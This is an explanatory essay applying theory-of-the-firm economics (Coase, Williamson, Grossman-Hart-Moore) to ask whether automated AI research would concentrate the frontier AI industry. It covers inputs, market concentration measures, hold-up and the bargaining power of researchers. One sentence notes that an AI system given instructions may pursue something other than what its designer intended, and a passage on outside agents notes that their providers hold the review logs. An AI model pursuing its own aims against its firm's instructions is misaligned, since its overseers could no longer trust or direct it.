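# Would Automated AI Research Concentrate or Fragment the Frontier AI Industry?

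## What automated AI research is and how concentration is measured

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers: choosing experiments, coding them, running them and interpreting the results. Most of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead this group at the end of 2026. As their models take over more of the research, the number of companies that can stay at the frontier may shrink or grow. Economists' tools for thinking about which is likelier come mainly from the theory of the firm, the branch of economics concerned with why companies do some work themselves and buy other work on the market.

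It is hard to tell in advance whether automation would concentrate or fragment the industry, because it makes expert labour cheap but not the other inputs. Expert labour used to be among the scarcest things an AI company needed. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals, and Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research thought that the people behind the biggest innovations might number only in the double digits. If software can do what those people do, entrants benefit because they can rent or copy it instead of hiring those people away from rivals.

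But automated AI researchers and their experiments run on expensive chips, so a newcomer that avoids the problem of hiring people must pay for computing power instead. It also may not be able to rent the best models. Researchers who spoke to Transformer in 2025 mostly thought that companies' internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, since companies attract investment by showing that they lead. Davidson expected this incentive to change once internal systems drove most of the progress, because a developer would then gain more by keeping its best model from rivals. By November 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford was stressing that AI companies have stronger models than they release. He added, as a loose figure, that they run them with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in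 2027*).

### The stages of production

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI capability as the output of layers of inputs. A working product needs a trained model and computers to serve it. The model needs computing power, data and algorithms, and the computing power needs chips, which are made with special tools. In this supply chain, firms nearer the raw inputs are called "upstream" and firms nearer the final user "downstream".

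| Stage | What it supplies | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tools | Design software, and machines that print circuits on silicon | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for software; ASML for the most advanced printing machines |
| Chips | AI accelerators (processors for training and running models) and the fast memory beside them | Nvidia, Google and Amazon as designers; TSMC as manufacturer; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory |
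| Data centres and cloud | Computing power for rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; also Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Models | Trained general-purpose models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta; in China, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Applications | Products that use the models | Coding assistants such as Cursor; the developers' own ChatGPT and Claude Code |

Electricity and minerals underlie all of this. Akimitsu counts them as stages too, and points out that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. A shortage of either can hold back every stage above it, even where no single firm dominates.

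The table lists Google under chips, cloud and models, and Google also sells applications. Anthropic buys most of its computing power from other companies, including Google. So vertical integration and reliance on outside suppliers already coexist in the industry.

### The tasks that make up AI research

"AI research" covers several kinds of work, and AI systems are much better at some than at others. The most useful general account is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It defines automation broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. It starts from the two main jobs at a frontier developer, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results, and decide which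 ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiencies, and build the datasets and simulated environments on which models train.

For following automation over time, Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder of four rungs, roughly from easiest to hardest to automate:

- software and hardware engineering, which includes debugging and managing computer clusters;
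- conducting experiments, with the data gathering and analysis that go with them;
- ideation, that is, proposing experiments and seeing what follows from the results;
- strategy and leadership, such as setting a direction for a whole research programme.

Data work spans the lower rungs and has already changed a good deal. Developers use language models to filter training data and grade answers, jobs that once needed human judgement. One workshop participant, who worked at a frontier developer, used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

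The order of the rungs matches the expectations of the AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024), who judged engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a finer breakdown and is named after the database economists use to split American jobs into tasks. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a list of human tasks could be the wrong measure if AI systems come to do research in a quite different way.

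At the leading developers in late 2026, AI writes nearly all the code and runs many of the experiments, while people still make most of the large decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80 percent in May. By November the company's amended prospectus put the figure for new code at over 90 percent and disclosed that the value of internal Claude use, at list prices, had passed payroll in April, as Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*. Code is the easier part of the work, and across AI research and development as a whole Claude "led" 26 percent in September, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In the same month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do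 well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set priorities and decide what to scale up. The best outside estimate of the combined effect is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace and tentatively credited AI with some 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives its range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

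*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a measure more directly relevant to industry structure, the capital share of research spending, which is the part that goes to equipment and computing rather than to people. If that share rises, access to finance and machines matters more in competition between developers and the ability to attract staff matters less, a change that lines of code cannot show.

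### Four ways automation could proceed

Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about where automated AI research leads, and Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views of how automation works. Each view has different implications for the number of developers, a question the workshop did not set out to study.

In one scenario, AI makes research more productive, better research produces better AI, and the productivity gains compound from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold or more. A developer a few months ahead might then widen its lead permanently. In a variant called a "fizzle," automation keeps increasing, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. Developers that are behind would then have time to catch up.

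Another picture rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems in which only some parts get faster. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the parts follow one another, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole process runs about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster, because the remaining fifth of the work would take as long as before. Bargaining power should then shift to whoever supplies the slow part, whether that is computing power, data or human judgement.

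In the last picture, the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it, and developers would presumably keep competing for them with large salaries.

Since the workshop, evidence from inside the companies has shifted towards supporting compounding gains. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Toner and colleagues warn that both camps can explain away contrary evidence, since a bottleneck that has not yet appeared may still slow progress later.

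### Three meanings of "concentration"

People who worry that AI will concentrate the industry can mean any of three things. It is worth keeping them apart.

Horizontal concentration, the usual sense of concentration in competition law, means that a few firms hold most of the activity at one stage of production. An example is three companies training frontier models instead of ten.

Vertical integration means one firm owns successive stages of production, such as chips, data centres and models. It does not necessarily reduce the number of firms at any stage.

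Concentration of control inside a firm concerns how many people have a real say in what the firm does. A company that depends on a thousand researchers has to keep them reasonably willing, because they can object or leave. If AI agents do the research, its leaders need the cooperation of far fewer people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with people still setting the direction. This hypothetical scenario shows how horizontal concentration and concentration of control can move in opposite directions. If a hundred people are enough to run a competitive developer, more companies can afford to try, so horizontal concentration may fall, but a small group within each company would control a very large research effort.

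### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

For horizontal concentration there is a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). One takes each firm's percentage share of a market, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The result runs from near 0, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Take four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

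40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms. Until 2023, their threshold was 2,500.

The index measures horizontal concentration, but not vertical integration or the automation of research. If the two smallest of the same four developers merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. If a chip maker buys the largest developer instead, the index stays at 3,000, although one firm now owns two stages. It also stays at 3,000 if the largest developer replaces nine tenths of its researchers with AI agents. If a cloud company starts its own developer and takes ten points of market share from the leader, the shares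 become 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, and the index drops to 2,400 even though vertical integration has increased.

The index can give different results for AI depending on whether shares are measured by usage, revenue or the number of models released. An index of sales leaves out a model that a developer keeps for its own research, even though that model may be the most important in the industry. Akimitsu finds that model development looks fragmented when measured by firm but highly concentrated when measured by country. He also finds modest concentration among models and cloud providers but severe concentration among the makers of chips and chip tools, which get less attention in public debate than the developers do.

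### Three candidates for the integrating asset

Economists who study the boundaries of firms ask which party to a relationship should own which assets. For automated AI research, the question is which input is the integrating asset, meaning the one whose owner has the strongest reason to own the other inputs too. There are three serious candidates.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train models, serve customers and run experiments. Automated researchers directly use the part that goes to experiments, called research compute. Anthropic observes that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would not by itself bring an enormous advance in capabilities. He thinks computing power and real-world data determine the pace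 of progress.

*Data* includes the text and images on which models train, and records that only certain firms have. A frontier developer has detailed logs of how its own staff and agents do AI research, but lacks the records that a hospital group or a manufacturer keeps about its own field. Toner and colleagues call those outside records "last-mile" data, and suggest that a company could automate AI research completely and still need them before its systems were much use in other fields.

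*Automated research labour* is the AI system that does the research, together with the software that directs it. Its owner can run as many copies as its computers allow and can use the system to improve itself. The owner can sell access to everyone, sell a weaker version, or use the system only in its own laboratory.

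## Transaction costs and asset specificity in the inputs to AI research

A frontier developer can buy compute, data or research labour as the need arises, sign a multi-year contract for it, or own whatever produces it. The economics of this choice goes back to the 1930s, when most economists described an economy that prices coordinate without central direction. Inside a firm, though, a worker changes departments because a manager orders the move, not because relative prices have changed. This raised the question of why firms exist if prices can coordinate production.

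In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because using the market has a cost. A buyer must find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. One long contract can replace many short ones, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer can foresee what it will want from the supplier. Such a contract therefore sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer settles the details later. Coase called a relationship in which the buyer directs resources this way a "firm". He expected firms to form around labour more than goods, because a buyer can usually describe the main features of a good in advance. Later economists called the costs of using the market transaction costs: the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms, and monitoring, enforcing and revising the contract.

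AI research is an extreme case of work that a buyer cannot describe in advance. Nobody knows in January which experiments will be worth running in June, because that depends on the results in between. A developer therefore hires researchers and directs them as it learns more. A company that rents an AI research agent can also redirect it from hour to hour, within the provider's terms of use, without employing anyone or owning any part of the agent. Some of what looks like a market purchase would then belong to the firm under Coase's definition. This is an inference, since Coase had only human workers in mind.

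### Where a firm stops growing

Coase gave three reasons why a single firm does not do everything, even if organising work internally saves money. The cost of organising each further transaction may rise as the firm grows. Managers with more to organise make more mistakes about where to put resources. Some inputs may cost a large firm more, for instance because people prefer to run a small business of their own. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or leaving it to another firm.

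Suppose a developer has ten datasets to clean, and finding and checking an outside contractor costs 4 for each. Managing the work internally costs 1 for the first dataset, 2 for the second, 3 for the third and so on, because managers have less attention to spare for each additional one. The developer should clean the first three itself and contract out the last six, while the fourth costs the same either way.

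Coase expected internal costs to rise faster when a firm's activities are far apart, differ in kind, or face frequent price changes. He also noticed that governments can affect the size of firms. A sales tax, for example, makes firms larger because it applies to a purchase between two firms but not to the same transaction inside one. By the same logic, a safety rule that applied to a model only once its developer sold access to it would favour developers that keep their best models for internal use.

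### Williamson on contracts that go wrong

Coase explained why a firm has a boundary, but his argument does not show which inputs a developer should buy and which it should own. It is also easy to abuse. The economist Stanley Fischer complained that one could rationalise almost any arrangement by assuming suitable transaction costs. Oliver Williamson (1979) quoted the complaint in *Transaction-Cost Economics* and tried to answer it by identifying the features of a transaction that make trouble likely.

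Williamson started from two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, meaning that people try to act rationally but cannot foresee or process everything, so all complex contracts are incomplete. The second is opportunism, which means pursuing one's own interest with guile. Williamson thought that some people are more opportunistic than others, but that it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Without opportunism, the gaps in a contract would do little harm, because both sides could promise to behave responsibly when something unexpected came up, and keep the promise.

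The gaps become dangerous when one side has invested in a specific asset, meaning one that loses much of its value if it leaves its intended use or partner. A standard delivery van is generic, because it can go to another user at little loss. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) lists several forms of specificity. A plant may stand next to its only customer, a machine may make a part for one buyer, or a supplier may have added capacity for a single order. Staff may also have skills that matter only in one relationship, and these can build up without planning as people learn to work together.

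Many suppliers may compete for a contract at the start. Once the winner has made investments specific to that buyer, it cannot easily find another buyer, and the buyer cannot easily find another supplier on good terms. Tadelis and Williamson call this change the "fundamental transformation" and the resulting condition bilateral dependency. They use a simple model to show why uncertainty alone does not make a market fail. Let *d* be the probability of a disturbance that the contract does not provide for, and *r* the probability that no other supplier can step in when it happens. The probability of a costly renegotiation is then *d* × *r*. If *d* is 0.6, that probability is 6 percent when *r* is 0.1 and 54 percent when *r* is 0.9. So although AI is a very uncertain business, a developer that can switch suppliers easily may still do best by buying its inputs.

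Williamson compares three ways of organising a transaction. In a market, each side keeps its own profits and so has a strong incentive to cut costs, but neither can order the other to adjust. Under common ownership, which he calls hierarchy, a manager can order both sides to change together, but the incentive to cut costs is weaker because neither side keeps what it saves. Under a long-term contract, which lies between the two, the parties remain separate firms but add safeguards such as audits, arbitration and advance payments.

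The best arrangement depends largely on the kind of adjustment the transaction is likely to need. Markets work well when each party can respond to prices on its own, but common ownership has the advantage when two stages of production must change at the same time. Boeing outsourced much of its 787 aircraft, including a highly specialised fuselage, and suffered serious delays because the suppliers put their own problems first. It took over the fuselage supplier in 2009. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) called the fuselage contract Boeing's worst outsourcing error and said that transaction cost theory would have prevented it.

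Tests in older industries broadly support the basic prediction that firms move from markets to long contracts to ownership as assets become more specific. Transaction frequency also matters, but its effect is ambiguous. Repeated dealings justify the expense of setting up an internal department, but, as Tadelis and Williamson point out, they also give an outside supplier a reputation to protect, which makes it safer to buy from.

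### A hold-up example

Hold-up means using a partner's sunk, relationship-specific investment to force better terms. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

A company can build a data centre for a cost of 10. The finished building would be worth 13 to one particular developer, so building it would create a net gain of 3. The two sides have no binding agreement on price, and they bargain once the building is up. By then the 10 is gone whatever happens. If the talks fail, the owner can put the building to its next best use, worth *x*, and the developer gets nothing. If they agree, they have 13 to share. The gain from agreeing is 13 − *x*, and an even split of that gain leaves the owner with

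*x* + (13 − *x*)/2 = (13 + *x*)/2.

| Value in next best use | Gain from agreeing | Owner receives | Owner's profit after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 9 | −1, so it does not build |
| 7 | 6 | 10 | 0, so it breaks even |
| 9.5 | 3.5 | 11.25 | 1.25, so it builds |

When the next best use is worth 5, the owner foresees the loss and doesn't start, although both sides could have profited. The owner breaks even when (13 + *x*)/2 = 10, where *x* is the value of the next best use, so *x* must be 7.

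Several protections could save the project. The developer could make a nonrefundable payment of 2 before construction. Later bargaining would still give the owner 9, for a total of 11, and the developer would keep 2. A price of 11.5 would also work if neither party could reopen it. But a new generation of chips may need more power or different cooling, and if the contract does not provide for the change, the parties will have to bargain again. The developer could also build the data centre itself and have no separate owner to bargain with. Grossman, Hart and Moore later worked out which of two parties should be the owner in such cases.

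The developer is also at risk. It may spend months adapting its software to the owner's machines, and the owner can then raise the price because the developer would lose that work by leaving.

How much of an asset's value a trading partner can threaten depends on how its next best use is defined. Williamson (1979) cites a definition by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, who measured this part of the value as the excess over what the second-highest-valuing *user* would pay. A data centre full of AI accelerators may be nearly useless for anything except AI, but if a second developer would pay almost as much for it as the first, the first cannot threaten much of its value.

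This suggests that horizontal concentration among developers could encourage vertical integration with their suppliers, a link that none of these economists drew for AI. While several developers are bidding for data centres, an owner who falls out with one can turn to another. If the number of developers shrinks, the owner's next best offer is likely to fall, perhaps from 9.5 to 5 in the earlier example. The data centre then becomes a more specific asset, even though the building itself has not changed. Its owner will want advance payment or a long contract, and the remaining developers will have more reason to build their own.

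### How the inputs to AI research compare

The table below rates ten inputs on Williamson's three dimensions (specificity, uncertainty and frequency). A further column rates how easily a buyer can check quality, because a buyer that cannot tell good work from bad has trouble enforcing any contract. The ratings and predictions are inferences from the theory, and nobody has measured them.

| Input | Specificity to one partner | Uncertainty | Frequency | Checking quality | Predicted arrangement |
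|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accelerators | Low: other developers want them | Medium: new generations arrive often | Repeated | Easy: run test programs | Market purchase or rental |
| Custom chips | High: one developer's workloads shape the design | High | Rare designs, repeated orders | Medium: possible only once they exist | Own the design, with a long contract for manufacture |
| Sites and power | High: cannot move once built | Medium | Rare | Easy: measure capacity and outages | Long contract with advance payment, or ownership |
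| Licensed data | Low: the seller can license it to others | Medium: value for training is unclear | Occasional | Medium: test a sample | Licence |
| Training environments | Low if standard, high if built around one model's weaknesses | High | Repeated | Hard: flaws show up during training | Buy the standard ones, make the others |
| Usage logs | Medium to high: tied to one product or codebase | Medium | Continuous | Medium: test a sample | Ownership |
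| Human researchers | Medium: general skills move, knowledge of the codebase does not | High | Continuous | Hard: an idea may take months to prove itself | Employment |
| AI research agents | Low off the shelf, higher once tuned to one codebase | High | Continuous | Easy for code with tests, hard for ideas | Rent for routine work, own for core research |
| Unpublished methods | Low: rivals could use them too | High | Occasional | Very hard before disclosure | Keep secret, or buy the company that has them |
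| Model weights | Low: other large clusters can run them | Medium | Rare | Easy through paid access | Keep the weights and sell access |

Published work supports only a few of these entries, and then only by analogy. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) treats compute as a generic asset that anyone can rent and proprietary data about a field as a specialised one. The paper is about companies that sell AI products to accountants, lawyers and hospitals. Such a company rents a tiny share of a cloud provider's machines and can leave at short notice. A frontier developer may need a whole site, with its own power supply, built to its requirements. Compute can therefore be generic for these companies but specialised for a frontier developer, even when the chips are identical.

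Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, applies Williamson's theory to AI agents that write software for ordinary businesses. He finds that a business which builds its software with such agents no longer depends on a software vendor but now depends on an AI provider. He considers the new dependence milder, because several providers offer comparable models and the business keeps its code. This supports rating off-the-shelf agents as low in specificity.

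But Klotz also points out that an outside provider can see the customer's source code, requirements and business logic. An ordinary manufacturer may not mind, since the AI provider does not make competing products. A frontier developer that rents a research agent from another frontier developer would be showing its unfinished research to a rival. Standard contracts offer some protection, since Hydari and Muzaffar report that the major providers exclude business customers' data from training by default, but they add that outsiders find it difficult to verify where observing usage ends and learning from it begins. A developer near the frontier may therefore want to own its research agents mainly to protect secrets rather than to avoid hold-up. Newcomers must rent from the leaders or make do with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

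Human researchers get a middling rating because part of what they know is hard to separate from where they work. Williamson (1979) borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A Hungarian factory imported a machine for blowing lamp bulbs, identical to one that worked well in Germany, but for a year it did not produce a single flawless bulb. The factory lacked know-how that nobody had written down. A researcher who moves between AI companies loses some knowledge of this kind and takes some along. An AI research agent works through text and code, so its employer can record what it does and give every copy the same instructions and notes. That makes its know-how easier to keep inside the firm, but also easier to steal all at once.

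Automated AI research may change these ratings. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes agents that write the connectors between different companies' software and update them when one side changes its system. If agents could also move training code cheaply from one maker's chips to another's, a developer would lose less by switching suppliers, and both standard and custom chips would become less specific. Training environments have already become cheaper to make internally, as the CSET workshop participant found when he built them with his employer's AI tools. Klotz describes the general effect in business software. Agents reduce the cost of custom work, so a firm can justify building for itself at a lower level of specificity than before.

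### Why secrets are hard to sell

Unpublished methods and model weights do not fit the theory neatly. Neither loses much value when another developer uses it, so if asset specificity were all that mattered, developers would trade them freely. Instead, developers mostly keep them to themselves because they are secrets.

A start-up that has found a way to train models with half the usual compute may struggle to sell it. A large developer cannot tell what the method is worth without seeing it, because the claim may be false or the developer may already know the method. Once it has seen the method, it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. A patent helps when an inventor can publish an invention and then catch imitators, but a training method is harder to protect because a finished model may carry few signs of how it was trained. The buyer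 also cannot be sure that the seller will not offer the same secret to other developers.

Access to a model is easier to sell, because the owner can keep the weights and customers can judge the answers for themselves. The owner still risks distillation, in which a customer trains a competing model on those answers.

For methods, the usual solution is for the start-up's founders to take jobs at the large developer or sell it the whole company, rather than sell the secret alone. AI may eventually offer another way. In discussing strategic games, *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that an artificial agent, unlike a person, might choose not to store what it has learned. The same ability could be applied to secrets, with a buyer's agent inspecting a method, running it, reporting a price and keeping no memory of the details. Both parties would have to trust the machine used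 for the inspection, and even the price alone would reveal something about the method.

The difficulty of selling a secret affects which input becomes the integrating asset, because a company that cannot sell its method has to use it, and for that it needs compute. Hydari and Muzaffar draw on the economist David Teece, who argued that when others can easily copy an innovation, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the assets needed to exploit it. In his classic case, EMI invented the CT scanner, but General Electric and Siemens had the factories, sales staff and service networks that hospitals relied on, and they built the larger business. If an innovation is hard to copy, the inventor can profit without owning all of those assets.

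Teece's argument suggests that the owners of compute will capture most of the value from AI research if methods leak quickly to many developers, through departing staff or published papers. If methods stay secret, a developer with better automated researchers can earn a great deal even while renting its compute. Automation could make secrecy easier by narrowing one of the main channels through which ideas have spread, since software agents do not change jobs or talk to friends at other companies.

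### Cheaper contracts and cheaper management

AI agents also affect the transaction costs themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents may come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. People usually want to finish a negotiation because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start early, hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. The paper predicts that as these costs fall, there will be significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy.

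The paper is mostly about consumer markets such as housing, jobs and shopping, and some of the effects it describes are harmful. When agents make applying for jobs almost effortless, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. Sellers may respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Some companies that supply agents train their own models and others build on someone else's. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether owning the model is essential, which is the main question for the structure of the AI industry. If ownership is essential, they expect the market for agents to become about as concentrated as the market for models.

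Klein and Wieczorek give a more definite argument for smaller firms. In older software systems, every component might need its own connection to every other, so 20 suppliers could mean 190 connections. If all of them follow one shared standard, 20 are enough. The remaining cost is checking the results. Specialised suppliers can displace large firms only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of suppliers working on it. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that sells infrastructure of this kind, so they have an interest in the outcome. Even so, they think the companies that train foundation models and run clouds may end up in winner-take-most markets while the firms that build on them fragment.

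*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also accepts that agents reduce transaction costs, but notes that different organisations may hold the model that does a task and the records needed to review it. A developer that hires an outside agent to run experiments might receive the results while the agent's provider keeps the detailed logs. If something looks wrong, the developer depends on the provider for evidence about the provider's own work.

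The cost of management is falling along with the cost of buying. Hadfield and Koh argue that the limits on firm growth seem intrinsic to humans and not to AI. People can share only some of what they know, and slowly, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Firms must also monitor and reward people, because most dislike work to some degree, but a developer can in principle design an agent that does not shirk.

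Hadfield and Koh also describe how a firm run with AI agents might keep growing. Agents generate data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of them at once. This would favour large firms within an industry. Skills that carry over from one field to another, along with lower coordination costs, would encourage the same firms to enter new industries. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. In the model, as the cost of keeping many capabilities within one firm falls and different markets come to value similar ones, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones active in many industries.

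Hadfield and Koh's argument depends on agents that reliably do what the firm wants, which they themselves doubt. They compare instructing an AI system to writing an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot specify everything and the system may pursue something else. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the costs of handing work from one agent to another. Each handoff uses computing power and time, and a summary may omit something important or shift in meaning. Somebody also has to verify the outcome. Adding agents to a project helps only while the gains from specialisation and parallel work exceed these costs, much as Coase said of adding transactions to a firm.

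Coase noted in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, so their effect on the size of firms depends on which changes more. Suppose that buying a service involves transaction costs of 6 and organising it internally costs 7, with everything else equal, so a developer buys it. If AI agents reduce the cost of buying to 3 and the cost of organising to 2, the developer brings the work inside. If they reduce the cost of buying to 1 and the cost of organising to 2, the developer continues to buy.

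Nobody has measured which cost is falling faster at frontier developers, but in theory agents do not reduce all transaction costs equally. Cheap agents should make buying more attractive where the main expense is finding sellers, comparing offers and drafting terms, as with licensed data or standard accelerators. They do much less to reduce hold-up. An agent can draft a contract that covers more contingencies and check a data centre's performance every minute, but it cannot raise the building's value to the next best user. Lower contracting costs also do little to help firms trade secrets, where the problem is disclosure.

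Management costs should fall most in research, because the workers are increasingly software that its owner can copy and direct. As a result, a developer will likely buy more of its standard inputs and keep more of its research in-house.

### Why a large firm cannot simply copy small ones

Williamson (2009) argues that a large firm cannot buy a small one, let it carry on exactly as before, and step in only when coordination would bring a clear gain, because this arrangement rests on promises nobody can enforce. He calls the combination replication and selective intervention. If it worked, the merged firm would never do worse than two separate firms and would sometimes do better, so firms could keep merging until a single company contained the whole economy.

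Suppose a frontier developer buys a ten-person company that makes training environments. To preserve the team's motivation, the developer promises to let it keep its profits. The team promises to take good care of equipment it no longer owns. The developer also promises to overrule the team only when doing so would produce a joint gain, and to report that gain honestly and share it as agreed.

Each promise is easy to break. The developer controls the accounts, so it can reduce the unit's profits by charging it more for computing time or overhead. Poor care of equipment is discovered late and is hard to prove. The developer can describe any interference as necessary. The unit cannot sue, because courts generally refuse to hear disputes between divisions of one firm. The people who built the company notice all this and work less hard, or leave. A larger firm also has more room for internal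 politics.

Williamson adds that the promises could hold if both sides and an arbiter had the same information and the arbiter cost nothing. No such arbiter existed when he wrote, but AI agents that log every decision and audit every internal charge might come closer to this. The owner would presumably control those agents too, though, and the team would have to trust them.

Automation weakens the limit more directly when the acquired unit is mostly software. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no satisfaction from being paid. AI research agents therefore wouldn't work less hard after an acquisition, as people do when they lose their share of the profits. The problem would remain for the few people who choose what the agents work on, since they could still leave and start a rival.

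## Who owns the research labour when it is software

A developer that buys a start-up gets its computers, code and data, but the start-up's researchers can resign the next day. The property-rights theory of the firm is built on this difference between assets and people. Grossman and Hart (1986) began the theory in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* by criticising transaction cost economics, which explained how dealings with a separate supplier go wrong but not why the same person would behave better as an employee. A self-interested supplier will still be self-interested on the payroll. Grossman and Hart based their theory on control of the supplier's assets, which a takeover does change.

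### Ownership as the right to decide

One of their examples is a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. Economists call this a residual control right, the owner's right to decide how to use an asset when the contract doesn't specify. A printer that owns the press can charge a high price for the second run, but it has much less bargaining power if the publisher owns the press.

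In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, such as the effort of setting up a well-run plant. Later they learn what needs doing, renegotiate, and split the gain evenly. Bargaining costs nothing, so they always reach an efficient decision, but the harm comes from their earlier choices about how much to invest. In making those choices, each manager gives half the weight to what he would get if the talks failed, even though they never do. A takeover strengthens the buyer's position if talks fail and weakens the other manager's, so the buyer invests more (sometimes too much) and the other manager less. Separate ownership works best when both managers' investments matter, and common ownership when one manager's investment matters far more than the other's.

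*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the power to exclude other people from an asset. In one example, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon and can expect a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with him alone, because another skipper is easy to find. The chef can then expect 120, so he learns it. The tycoon should own the yacht even though he invests nothing, because the chef's skill is worthless without the tycoon.

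Hart and Moore remark that, in the absence of slavery, buying a firm gives the boss no direct control over its workers' human capital. A tycoon who owns a yacht has influence over its chef but doesn't own the chef's skill. Grossman and Hart make the same point about a law firm with one lawyer and one client, where buying the firm may not help the client get special service from the lawyer. An AI company that consisted only of researchers and rented computers would be a poor purchase for the same reason.

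### When the firm can do without its researchers

Automation turns part of this human capital into something a firm can own. A researcher can take her know-how to a rival, but a firm that owns a model's weights can copy them and withhold them from everyone else. The following example uses hypothetical numbers to show how this affects bargaining.

A project is worth 100 if a firm and its researchers work on it together. Without an agreement, the researchers could earn 40 elsewhere and the firm could make 20 from its other assets. Working together therefore adds 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. An even split of that gain gives the researchers 60 and the firm 40.

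Now suppose the firm has research software and can make 90 on its own. Other employers have similar software, so the researchers' best outside offer has dropped to 5. Working together adds only 100 − 90 − 5 = 5. The researchers get 7.5 and the firm gets 92.5. The project is still worth 100, but 52.5 of that has moved from the researchers to the firm.

The researchers' loss depends heavily on that drop in their outside offer. If only one firm had the software, its researchers could still earn 40 elsewhere. They would leave, because they add only 10 to what the firm can make without them, and its rivals would gain their skills. So a developer that automates well ahead of its rivals may, for a time, make it easier for those rivals to recruit. Researchers lose most of their bargaining power only once automation has spread through the industry.

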